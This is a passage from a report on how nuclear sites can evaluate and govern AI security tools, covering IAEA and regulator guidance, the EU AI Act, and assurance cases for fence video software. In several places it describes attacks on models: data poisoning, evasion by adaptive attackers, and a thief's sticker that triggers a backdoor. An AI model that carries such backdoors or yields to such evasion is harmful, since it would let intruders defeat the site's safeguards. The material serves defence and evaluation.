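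Two guides from 2021 cover computer security, one for a country's whole security system and the other for individual facilities. A 2018 guide covers the computers that control plant equipment. Under these guides, operators should rank their systems by importance and protect the most important ones most strictly. An alarm filter at a plutonium store would then need stronger controls than a program that searches old maintenance reports. The evidence is largely the operator's own risk assessments, security plans and exercise results. A 2020 guide on insider threats recommends combining measures such as background checks, limited access and surveillance, and testing whether they work. An AI monitor could be one of those measures.

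Nilsson found in April 2025 that the IAEA's security guidance did not yet address AI directly. Hewes seems more positive in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Change Information and Computer Security in the Nuclear World* (2023), an article for the IAEA's own magazine, writing that the computer security guidance includes human checks that help a facility decide which processes AI may automate. Both accounts can be right, because a general rule about human checks applies to an AI tool even if the rule wasn't written with AI in mind. But such a rule gives an evaluator no method for testing a model against an adaptive attacker.

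The IAEA is also revising its guide to protecting sensitive information, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025). The draft had reached the stage at which the agency decides whether to consult further and edits the text. The guide matters for AI because operators have to decide which plant data a supplier may receive for training or repairs.

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, leaves the safety and security aspects of AI to a separate publication. It gives experts' opinions, not a consensus of member states, and creates no obligations. A developer can use it for advice on building and maintaining a tool, but shouldn't cite it as evidence that the tool is secure.

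Some of the advice still applies to security tools. It tells developers to start by asking why they need AI and what makes it better than other technologies for the problem. It also warns that 100% accuracy usually points to a problem with the test data, such as too few examples or too much similarity to the training data. Under this advice, models that developers freeze after training need most checks only once per version, while models that keep learning need continuous or repeated checks.

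Other advice in the report needs care when applied to security. The report describes making a fire detector more sensitive, so that it misses fewer fires but gives more false alarms. This is sensible for fires, but an intruder can set off false alarms deliberately until the guards stop responding. The report also uses "misuse" to mean that operators rely too much on automation, so its discussion of misuse does not cover thieves or malicious managers.

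The IAEA's research project J02024, *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies*, is meant to fill part of the security gap. The IAEA approved it on 30 April 2025 as a coordinated research project, which brings together institutes from several countries to work on one problem. The participants are to identify the main weaknesses of AI systems at nuclear facilities and ways to protect them. They are also to develop assessment tools and training so that facilities and countries become "informed consumers" of AI.

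The IAEA's project page lists the project as new, with the agency still collecting or evaluating proposals. Such projects usually take several years, so a site buying a tool in 2026 can't wait for the results. The results will be research that regulators may use, not requirements. The IAEA (2025) also scheduled a five-day meeting on AI for nuclear security in October 2025.

### What three regulators would want to know

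In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It is for developers as well as operators and other regulators. According to its disclaimer, it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance. If one of the three accepts a tool, the other two don't have to. Still, these regulators would judge an application, so the paper is a good indication of what their staff will ask.

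The regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. A program that suggests where to place cameras could do serious harm if it left a gap, but engineers have time to check its output. An alarm filter that discards alarms during an intrusion leaves almost no time for checking. For such systems, the regulators want either reliable AI or sturdier equipment that limits the damage when the AI fails.

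They recommend a gap analysis, because the existing nuclear standards were written before anyone planned to use AI this way. For an alarm filter, it might go as follows:

1. The operator lists the standards that already apply, such as those for alarm stations, software and computer security.
2. The operator marks each requirement that the tool can't meet because it uses AI. A reviewer may be unable to explain why the model discarded a particular alarm, for example.
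3. The operator finds another control for each gap. Ordinary software could prevent the filter from ever discarding an alarm from the vault.

The third step is much like the fuel plant's ticket software, which accepts only listed equipment and actions. The regulators suggest that limiting a model's possible outputs may let an operator trust the whole system without fully trusting the model. They also advise using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI.

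The regulators think that no method exists to calculate the failure probability of an AI component, and that most AI systems are too complex for tests alone to give much assurance. A detection rate from a trial, like the one in the earlier calculation with 59 intruders, can't be converted into a general probability of failure. The regulators are therefore right to want other evidence too, such as the training data's history and the design of the surrounding system.

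The paper also gives detailed guidance on the period after installation. Operators should watch for data drift, which occurs when conditions at the site no longer resemble the training data, and remember that retraining can introduce new errors. The regulators give the example of software trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building and then moved to a room with safety equipment. Moving a fence camera to another site raises the same problem.

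The regulators cover security in less detail. They note that attackers can corrupt training data and that AI probably offers more points of attack than conventional software, but they don't describe how to test for either. They exclude the danger that outsiders will use AI to break into plants, and they don't discuss what someone could gain by stealing a working AI tool.

### General frameworks for AI and for industrial equipment

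NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. It has four parts: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe the system, its purpose and the people it affects), measure (test it and track the results) and manage (act on what the tests show). It doesn't set pass marks. Each organisation chooses its own measures and records why, so two suppliers can follow the framework and produce very different evidence. The insider checklists that Baweja and colleagues based on NIST's principles have the same weakness.

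NIST adapts the framework to particular subjects in documents called profiles. Its 2024 profile for generative AI lists 12 risks, including access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it is relevant to a weapons-query classifier. In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft of a profile that links AI to its general cybersecurity framework. The draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A buyer who refers to it in a contract should name the exact version, because drafts change. NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, which testers can use as a checklist.

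Also in December 2025, US, Australian and other national agencies published four voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology. They are meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. The principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in this setting, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. According to Digital Watch, they cover threats including prompt injection, data poisoning, drift and outputs that nobody can explain.

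The principles suit software that monitors a plant's network or pumps better than they suit background checks or a search assistant. They also depend on the site having good basic records. Digital Watch reports that Sam Maesschalck, an engineer who works on such equipment, warned that incomplete equipment lists and insufficient data could undermine security when a site adds AI. A network monitor can't distinguish an unauthorised device from a forgotten one if the plant's equipment list is incomplete.

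International standards are another source that a buyer can cite. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish them jointly. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. Nilsson lists eight that bear on AI, including:

- ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems
- ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks
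- ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on assessing whether neural networks are robust
- ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and the safety of equipment

Of these frameworks, suppliers are most likely to advertise ISO/IEC 42001, because an outside auditor can certify that they meet it. The certificate shows that a supplier has procedures for managing AI, but not that its camera software detects intruders. A supplier could follow every procedure, record that the software misses 12% of people who crawl, and keep the certificate.

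Nuclear standards for AI are at an early stage. BSI's *Nuclear facilities instrumentation and control and electrical power systems artificial intelligence applications* describes an overview for the IEC committee on nuclear control equipment. The overview proposes a structure for a future series of standards and a new working group to write them. In 2024, CNSC, ONR and NRC thought nuclear standards for AI were unlikely to be ready soon. Until then, they recommend starting from existing standards, including IEC 62645 on the cybersecurity of nuclear plants.

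### The EU AI Act and its gaps

The EU AI Act is the only general AI law among these sources, and it also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The attacks they must address include poisoning and evasion. Before selling the system, developers must show that it meets these requirements, although for many uses they can do the assessment themselves. A substantial change requires a new assessment.

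The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It is unclear whether this exempts the alarm filter at a privately owned power plant. The state defines the threat the plant must withstand, but the owner buys the software and may use it mainly to meet licence conditions. A supplier who sells the same filter to warehouses would struggle to argue that it is exclusively for national security.

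Even a tool within the Act's scope may not count as high-risk. The result depends on the use:

- Software that monitors how employees behave at work is on the high-risk list, so an insider monitor probably qualifies. An employer also has to tell staff before using a high-risk system at work.
- Face recognition that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be is not on the list.
- Safety components of the electricity supply are on it. The Act's preamble includes systems that directly protect critical infrastructure from physical harm, which could cover a power plant's fence software, but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

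A plutonium store generates no electricity, so its fence software might be exempt from duties that the Act imposes on the same software at a power plant, even though a theft from the store could be far worse. Lawmakers wrote the Act to protect people's health, safety and rights, not to rank nuclear sites by what a thief could steal. An operator therefore can't use a tool's risk category under the Act to judge how much security testing it needs.

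The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July delays them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The Act's ban on software that infers employees' emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so suppliers of behaviour monitoring should check that rule now.

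### How well do the documents cover the main risks?

| Source | Model attacks | Misuse | Suppliers | Testing | Human oversight | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA security guides | Not specifically | Insiders and sensitive information | Separate 2022 publication | Security exercises, no AI tests | General human checks | General change control |
| IAEA deployment report | Left to another publication | Not covered | Briefly | Yes | In detail | Yes |
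| CNSC, ONR and NRC | Briefly | Hardly | Briefly | Yes, but not sufficient alone | In detail | In detail |
| NIST framework and profiles | Yes | In general terms | Yes | Yes, no pass marks | Yes | Yes |
| Operational technology principles | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes, no pass marks | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC AI standards | Partly | In general terms | In general terms | Methods, no nuclear pass marks | In general terms | Yes |
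| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Foreseeable misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These rules and frameworks cover misuse least well. The IAEA's guides cover insiders and secret information, but not a tool that can combine hundreds of harmless documents in seconds. The Act calls for developers to consider foreseeable misuse, mainly because it might harm people's health, safety or rights. None of these documents calls for developers to measure how much a tool would help someone plan a theft, for example through the exercise in which two groups search a mock site for weaknesses.

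A "yes" for testing may also cover very different tests. None of the documents specifies how long an independent team should spend trying to defeat a model or how many attempts it should make. A supplier could run a fixed set of old attacks, report the results and plausibly claim to have tested for evasion. Nasr and colleagues showed that such a test can produce almost no successful attacks on a defence that adaptive attackers beat most of the time. A buyer who wants an adaptive test therefore has to specify it.

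### Does anyone have to prove that a tool improves security?

None of the sources in the table requires proof that a site is more secure with the tool than without it, though some come fairly close.

CNSC, ONR and NRC write that the consequences of an AI failure may be tolerable, particularly if the safety benefit "demonstrably outweighs" the risk. Their example is a robot that handles material in a glove box (a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through gloves). The robot might damage the cabinet, but using it may be worthwhile if it spares workers a large radiation dose. This differs from a net security test because it concerns safety and appears in a paper without legal force. It also weighs the benefit against the risk of AI failure without mentioning the loss of any patrol or sensor that the operator removes.

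Elsewhere, the regulators do consider effects on the whole plant. They describe software that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. Even if the software works as designed, the turbine could shut down more often and put extra strain on the reactor's safety systems. An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to video software that leads a site to cancel a foot patrol. But the regulators present the turbine case as an example of an unexpected risk, not as a test that an applicant must pass.

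NIST's framework recommends that organisations compare a system's expected benefits and costs with suitable benchmarks and consider alternatives that don't use AI. An operator could use the site's security without the tool as the benchmark, but it could also choose a less demanding one, such as the supplier's previous product. The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's remaining risks to be acceptable, but a system can meet that requirement without improving security.

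The strongest rule is an older one that does not mention AI. Under section 50.54(p) of the NRC's regulations, a nuclear power plant may change its security plans without the agency's prior approval only if the change does not reduce their effectiveness. An operator that wants to replace a patrol with software must therefore consider what the plan would lose as well as what it would gain.

The rule still leaves three gaps. First, it requires only that a change not reduce security, so an expensive tool that adds nothing can pass. Second, it applies to the written plan, but a tool can weaken a site without any change to the plan if staff stop checking its output. Third, whether a tool reduces security depends on the attacker. The alarm filter in the earlier example improved timely detection against most attackers but reduced it against those who could defeat the model. An operator whose design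 basis threat does not include attackers with that ability could truthfully report an improvement. The wording of the rule may also change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, including those on reactor security, by November 2026.

### Should there be new rules for nuclear AI?

Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, argue for a new system of governance. They believe the industry is adopting AI quickly and largely without oversight, which could create unexpected security weaknesses. Waiting for a failure to reveal these weaknesses would be dangerous, because the decisions that cause a disaster may be made decades earlier. At Fukushima, the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators were settled before construction began. Choices about training data or which staff to replace could have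 similarly delayed effects.

Verma and Williams also doubt that existing methods can simply be extended to AI. In several industries, companies present a safety case, a structured argument that a design is safe enough. They found few attempts to do this for AI, and the two examples they cite concern hypothetical systems. Mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly also have limits and may not suit some AI applications.

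They propose anticipatory governance, which means looking for problems while there is still time to change course. This would include drawing on the history of similar technologies, watching for early signs of trouble and involving the public as well as experts, with support from a global observatory. At a minimum, they want people to declare their use of AI in every part of nuclear work.

For security tools, that last idea needs a restriction, because an attacker could learn from a public register of which plants use which alarm filter what product to buy and practise on. Regulators could keep the register confidential and still use it to warn every affected site when someone finds a flaw. The proposal also lacks a rule for what evidence a tool needs before a site may rely on it, so someone would have to write one even with an observatory.

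Nilsson argues for using the existing framework. The treaties set goals and leave the methods to states, and their principles are general enough to include AI. Revising them would also be slow. States began work on strengthening the physical protection convention in 1999 and approved the amendment in 2005, but it took effect only in 2016. If a new amendment took that long, the AI systems it described would be obsolete before it applied.

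*Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025) compares the obstacles to AI with those that nuclear plants faced when they moved from analogue to digital equipment. The comparison only partly supports adapting existing rules. Engineers can usually inspect conventional software line by line, but they can't tell from a neural network's weights what it will do when someone wears a particular sticker.

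General principles are weak mainly because an operator can claim to follow them without doing much. For example, an operator could count either a year of adaptive tests or a supplier's certificate as "quality assurance". The nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC accept that nuclear standards for AI do not yet provide enough assurance where a failure would have serious consequences.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different levels of regulation. Nilsson doubts the value of amending treaties but wants the IAEA to review its guidance so that it covers how to check whether information is authentic and whether anyone has manipulated software. She would also include AI in the nuclear security peer reviews that countries request. Verma and Williams do not ask for a treaty amendment. A regulator could accept both arguments by leaving the treaties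 alone and adding AI-specific tests to guidance and licence conditions, which are much easier to revise than treaties.

A guide seems the better course for attacks on models. The general duty to withstand the design basis threat already covers a thief with a sticker that triggers a backdoor, provided the state includes such a thief in its description of the threat. Operators lack a specific instruction to look for the backdoor, which a guide can supply. For misuse, existing rules on secrecy are a starting point, but regulators would also have to ask what the tool lets someone do that they couldn't do before.

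Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, reports that at an IAEA symposium in December 2025, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy called for faster approval of new nuclear plants and suggested that AI could limit the human share of running a plant to 5%. The publisher objects that AI increases the need for regulation. Bahran was talking about building and operating plants rather than guarding them, but a plant with few staff would also have fewer people to notice that an alarm filter had failed.

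Any new rule also needs regulators who can judge the evidence, and they are only beginning to develop that expertise, according to *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector*. Verma and Williams worry that if most people who understand both AI and nuclear engineering work for the industry, the regulator may come to depend on the companies it supervises. Regulators could gain experience by practising on an invented case. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise run by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, in which experts from across the nuclear field worked on a mock case of AI monitoring power plants in real time. The case covered security and safeguards as well as safety. In a similar exercise on an alarm filter, a team could secretly plant a backdoor beforehand to test whether the regulators'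 questions would expose it.

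## How does the evidence become a decision to deploy, restrict or reject?

By the end of testing, a site has trial results, network diagrams, a contract and a list of worries. An assurance case organises them into an argument that the tool is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its main parts:

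- A claim asserts something about the system, such as "the software detects at least 95% of people who reach the fence".
- Evidence is a set of facts that bear on the claim, such as the results of 93 mock intrusions.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for instance because the test intruders used the methods a real one would.
- A defeater is a reason that the claim may be false, or that the evidence or argument may not support it.

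*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a recording of someone crossing the fence unnoticed. An undercutting defeater only removes a reason to believe the claim. If all the test intruders wore orange vests, the software might still detect 95% of real intruders, but the trials wouldn't show it. A rebutting defeater usually requires a site to change the tool or the claim, while an undercutting one may only require better evidence.

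A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines their use for the most advanced AI models. Mulvana and colleagues (2024) explored how to build such a case for a robot that uses AI to process nuclear material in a glove box. They noted that no mature regulatory regime existed for autonomous systems in nuclear settings.

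In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, the London consultancy Adelard shares much of Verma and Williams's doubt about extending safety cases to AI. Adelard considers it infeasible at present to show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software. The operator's safety case therefore has to justify the whole system around the AI by showing at least one of three things: that a failure of the AI would do no harm, that something else would prevent the harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it adds. The operator also has to show that the AI is better than the alternatives, because even a random number generator could be harmless if its output were limited.

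### A case for video software at a fence

Suppose a site has vibration sensors that detect 85% of people who climb its fence. It wants to replace them with video software that meets the requirements set earlier, including a detection rate of at least 95%. The main claim is that the replacement would make the site more secure overall. Five narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
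|---|---|---|
| The software detects intruders at the required rate | One miss in 93 varied mock intrusions, and a separate adaptive test | Only eight of the 93 took place in fog |
| It fails visibly | Testers unplugged cameras, froze the picture and stopped the program, and the alarm station got a warning each time | A missed intruder produces no warning |
| It opens no uncontrolled network path | An outside team tried to break in and found no route | The supplier's remote maintenance link was off that day |
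| It reveals nothing useful about guards | Ordinary users cannot open the patrol schedule | The alert log records guards walking past, so a month of entries reveals their routine |
| It stays within its tested limits after updates | The contract lets the site refuse any untested version | New lamps or a new building could change the picture without a software update |

The site can deal with four of these defeaters fairly quickly. The claim that failures will be visible is too broad because, as Adelard points out, an AI error can look plausible and leave no symptom. A missed intruder looks the same to the operator as an empty fence. A low confidence score from the model is not a dependable warning either, since there is little evidence that these scores match the probability of a correct answer. The site can narrow the claim to equipment faults and have a guard walk a different stretch of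 fence each day to check that the software still detects people.

For the network claim, the site removes the maintenance link and repeats the test with everything else connected. For the claim about guards, it restricts access to the log and deletes patrol entries after each shift. The contract should also forbid the supplier from training its models on the site's footage, because models sometimes reproduce whole segments of their training data, as Baweja and colleagues warn. The site should then revise the claim about guards to state that the log reveals at most one shift's patrols, and only to vetted staff.

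The last claim needs a rule that covers more than software updates. The site therefore requires approval from the person responsible for the case before anyone changes the cameras, the lighting or the view of the fence.

### One unresolved defeater

The software detected all eight intruders in fog, but eight successes show only that the detection rate is at least about 69%, at 95% confidence. The site has fog on about 30 nights a year. An intruder can wait for one of those nights, so the rarity of fog is less reassuring here than it might be in a safety case, where accidents aren't timed to coincide with bad weather.

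*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a similar problem, a defeater to the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. Developers can defeat the defeater, mitigate it, or keep it as a residual doubt, perhaps after changing the system or the case. For the fence, these options would mean:

- **Defeat it.** The site runs 59 varied trials in fog without a miss, which could take all winter.
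- **Mitigate it.** A visibility meter tells the alarm station when conditions are outside the tested limits, and extra guards patrol the fence. The site doesn't have enough guards to do this on 30 nights.
- **Accept the doubt.** This might be reasonable for an outer car park, but not for a store of plutonium.

Until the winter trials are complete, the site can restrict the software to advisory use. The vibration sensors still raise alarms as before, and guards still respond to every one. The software may draw a box around a person on the screen or raise an additional alert, but it can't cancel an alarm. Adelard gives almost the same example of an AI system at the "advice" level, one that highlights a person in a security camera feed.

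With this restriction, the site no longer has to show that the software detects 95% of intruders in fog, because the vibration sensors can still detect any intruder it misses, as they do now. Instead, the site has to show that the software helps in clear weather and doesn't interfere with the old system in fog.

Restricting what a tool may do limits the harm from a wrong output, but not necessarily the harm from its network connections or the information it stores. Advisory use would therefore not solve every problem in the table. If the supplier refused to remove its maintenance link, an attacker could use it to enter the network even if the software controlled no alarms. The site should then reject the product unless it can run the software on isolated equipment.

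The decision depends on which defeaters remain unanswered. The site can deploy the tool for the proposed use if none remain or if it can tolerate those that do. If it could tolerate them only in a narrower use, it can restrict the tool to that use. If no useful restriction would make them tolerable, it should reject the tool. High scores on four claims can't compensate for an unanswered defeater under the fifth, such as an open network path.

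### When does human review count as evidence?

Even an advisory tool can make the site less secure. Suppose the fog is so thick that the software detects nobody. Before the site installed it, operators sent a guard to every vibration alarm, so they responded to 85% of intruders. If they now ignore 40% of these alarms because the software shows an empty fence, the figure falls to:

0.85 × 0.60 = 51%

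The operators have begun to cancel alarms themselves, although the software has not cancelled any. The claim that a person checks the output therefore needs evidence too. Adelard notes that supervision works only if the supervisor can recognise when to intervene and then do so successfully. It also warns that organisations often put a person in the process as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for AI errors that may be hard to identify.

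Reviewers need enough time to check each alarm. An operator who receives 240 alarms in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the operator can check only 160, even without a break. The case should include timings from a busy shift, since an average over a quiet month would hide this problem.

Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the tool, such as a thermal image, the vibration sensor's signal or a report from a guard at the fence. An explanation generated by the tool is a poor substitute. Adelard says that explanations help only if they are correct and the operator can understand them, and that current methods do not meet this standard.

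Finally, reviewers need the authority to overrule the software. An operator who sends guards out against its advice, finds nobody and gets a reprimand will probably not do it again. The site's procedures can let operators send a guard at any time without justifying the decision first. The site should also check how often operators overrule the software. If nobody has done so in six months, either the software has made no noticeable mistakes or people have stopped checking.

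Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when the reviewer should have questioned it. Baweja and colleagues warn of it but don't report how often it happens. Adelard describes several causes without measuring them. Operators may assume that a tool works equally well in all conditions, that it has considered everything they know, or that success on easy examples means it will succeed on hard ones. People who doubt their own ability may also defer to the tool.

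Even a precise error rate from another workplace might not apply to this alarm station, so the site should run its own experiment. It could divide its operators into two similar groups and show both the same 40 recordings, including 20 with an intruder that the software misses. One group would see only the recordings, and the other would also see the software's output. Suppose operators in the first group find an average of 18 of the 20 intruders, and those in the second find an average of 11. Unaided operators could find most of the intruders, so the second group probably missed more because they trusted the software.

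The site should include recordings in which the software is right, or operators may simply learn to disagree with it. It should also repeat the experiment after several months of use.

When a vibration alarm sounds, it may help for the operator to decide whether to send a guard before seeing the software's output. Adelard suggests a similar use of AI, in which it alerts operators when it disagrees with them but leaves the final decision to them. Deciding first keeps the operator's judgement more independent of the software's, although operators may become careless if they expect the software to catch their mistakes. The site can repeat the experiment with this arrangement to see whether operators miss fewer intruders.

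### Who should own the case, and who should challenge it?

The site's licence holder should own the case. *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation*, a set of slides that draws on ONR's principles, says that a safety case exists mainly to give the licence holder the information needed to manage a facility safely. A supplier can provide test results and explain how the model works, but it doesn't know how many operators are on duty at night and can't order the site to keep its old sensors.

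One named person within the organisation should be responsible for the decision. The head of physical security would be a reasonable choice if that person can delay the purchase and withdraw the tool. A project manager whose bonus depends on meeting a deadline would be a poor choice.

Several people should challenge the case, because they will notice different problems. An outside testing team can attack the software, a network specialist can look for hidden connections, and alarm-station staff can explain what happens during a night shift. Staff should be able to report a suspected problem before they can prove it. Adelard separates suspecting an error from confirming one, and recommends that operators act on the suspicion even if an investigation might find no fault.

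In the UK, the justification for a computer-based safety system must already have two parts. Production excellence covers how well the developers specified, built and tested the system. Independent confidence-building measures are assessments by someone else of whether it is fit for its purpose. Adelard finds that both are harder to achieve for AI, because good development practice is still unsettled and outside assessors can often do little more than test the model's outputs. An independent review can therefore find faults but can't establish that there are no others.

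People who help design a case should not also approve it. ONR (2026) kept these roles apart in a seven-month project on AI that interprets images. More than 20 people from ten organisations, including regulators and companies, discussed how to provide assurance and how AI fits into existing safety cases. ONR says the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent regulatory team will make any future decisions. This let the participants explore ideas without committing the regulator to accept a product.

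The case needs protection too, because its list of unresolved defeaters could reveal to an intruder when the tool may fail, such as on a foggy night. The site can limit most reviewers to the parts they need, but at least one independent reviewer should see the whole case, because two minor weaknesses may combine into a serious one.

### Reopening the case and withdrawing the tool

If the software passes the winter trials and goes into full use, the site still has to know what would make it reconsider. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasoning and assumptions behind each defeater, along with its potential impact, so that reviewers can reassess it if circumstances change. For the fog defeater, one assumption might be that the lamps stay at the height used in the trials. If someone lowers them, more light may reflect off the fog, and the site has to reopen the case.

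| What happens | Immediate response | Before full use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody may have tampered with the model | Disconnect it | Investigate, install a trusted version and repeat all tests |
| A researcher publishes a way to hide from the software | Restrict it to advisory use | Test it against an attacker who uses the method |
| It misses three or more of the 20 monthly planted tests | Restrict it to advisory use | Find the cause and repeat the affected trials |
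| The site changes the lamps, cameras or view | Restrict it to advisory use on that stretch | Repeat the trials there |
| The site cuts alarm-station staff | Restrict it to advisory use and restore the old staffing | Repeat the human-review experiment with the smaller team |
| The state revises the design basis threat | Check the revision against the attackers used in testing | Test any new methods, with restrictions if the gap is serious |

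The site should also review the case every year, because small changes can add up without any one of them triggering a review.

A shift supervisor should be able to disconnect the software at once, without a manager's permission. Restoring it should require the agreement of the case's owner and an independent reviewer. Restoring is deliberately harder because disconnecting good software for a night does little harm if the old sensors work, while restoring a corrupted model could let an intruder in. An insider could abuse the power to disconnect the software, so the system should immediately alert a second person when it is disconnected.

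Disconnecting the software is safe only if the site has another monitoring system to fall back on. Baweja and colleagues recommend keeping traditional monitoring alongside automated systems and holding regular exercises so that people stay skilled at using it. For the fence, this means maintaining the vibration sensors, buying spare parts and running some shifts without the video software. Sensors that measure something directly are also worth keeping because, as Scott Purvis of the IAEA says in Hewes's article, it is especially hard to ensure the integrity of a model's output when the model replaces them.

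Keeping both systems reduces the savings that may have been the reason for buying the software. An operator may eventually want to remove the vibration sensors, but that decision needs a new case. Without the sensors, every disconnection of the software would leave a gap in the fence's protection, unless the site had another backup ready.

Updates may be the most expensive part of maintaining the case. A change to a model's training can affect its behaviour on any input, including ones unrelated to the fault the developer meant to fix. Adelard therefore expects almost any such change to require complete revalidation. If a supplier releases a new model every month and the site can afford only one full set of trials a year, the site has to skip 11 of the 12 versions, some of which may contain security fixes. Before buying, the site should ask whether the supplier can fix ordinary software faults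 without changing the model, and should reject the product if the site can't afford to keep the evidence current.

Some events should end the tool's use permanently, such as the supplier ending support or repeated repairs failing to correct the same weakness. The owner should define these events before installation, when nobody has to defend money already spent on the tool.

### Do assurance cases encourage people to confirm what they already believe?

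People who write an assurance case are usually trying to show that a system is acceptable, so they may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) acknowledges that this confirmation bias is a natural concern. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, to show the danger of focusing only on proving a claim. A long document with a diagram and hundreds of references can also make a weak argument look rigorous.

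Independent reviewers are a good defence, but *Assurance 2.0* notes that they usually arrive near the end. By then, the site may have bought the cameras and reassigned the guards, which makes rejection much more expensive. The reviewers should see the main claim and the proposed tests before the trials begin, while they can still ask for 59 test intrusions in fog instead of eight.

*Assurance 2.0* also proposes making defeaters a required part of the case, and writing a counter-case that argues for the opposite conclusion. For the fence, an outside team could try to show that the software makes the site easier to enter. The team should write its first draft of the counter-case before reading the supplier's argument, so that it isn't limited to the points the supplier chose to discuss.

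Listing defeaters does not remove the bias by itself. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic method, the search for defeaters can become superficial and depend on the reviewers' expertise. Whoever writes the assurance case can also choose objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* describes "confidence-inflating" defeaters and warns that people can manipulate even numerical measures of confidence. A supplier that lists 40 defeaters and dismisses 38 may look thorough even if none of the 40 mentions fog.

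Language models might help to find objections that people have missed, and *CoDefeater* tested this idea in two case studies. A site could use a model to suggest questions, provided the model ran on a computer approved for the sensitive details in the case. People would still need to judge the answers, and a long list of trivial objections could distract them from a serious one.

Too much caution is also a danger. *Assurance 2.0* warns that it can fill a case with unnecessary evidence and lead people to reject good systems. If the old sensors miss 15% of intruders, rejecting better software leaves that risk in place. Reviewers should have to explain how each defeater could affect the decision, and the owner should have to explain each dismissal.

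Adelard develops software for writing assurance cases, so it has a commercial interest in them, and none of this work shows that sites with such cases suffer fewer intrusions. The method is still useful because it lets others examine and challenge the reasoning. A reviewer can check whether the process changed anything. If the people who wrote the case dismissed every defeater and the tool went into service exactly as the supplier proposed, they may have written it to justify a decision the site had already made.
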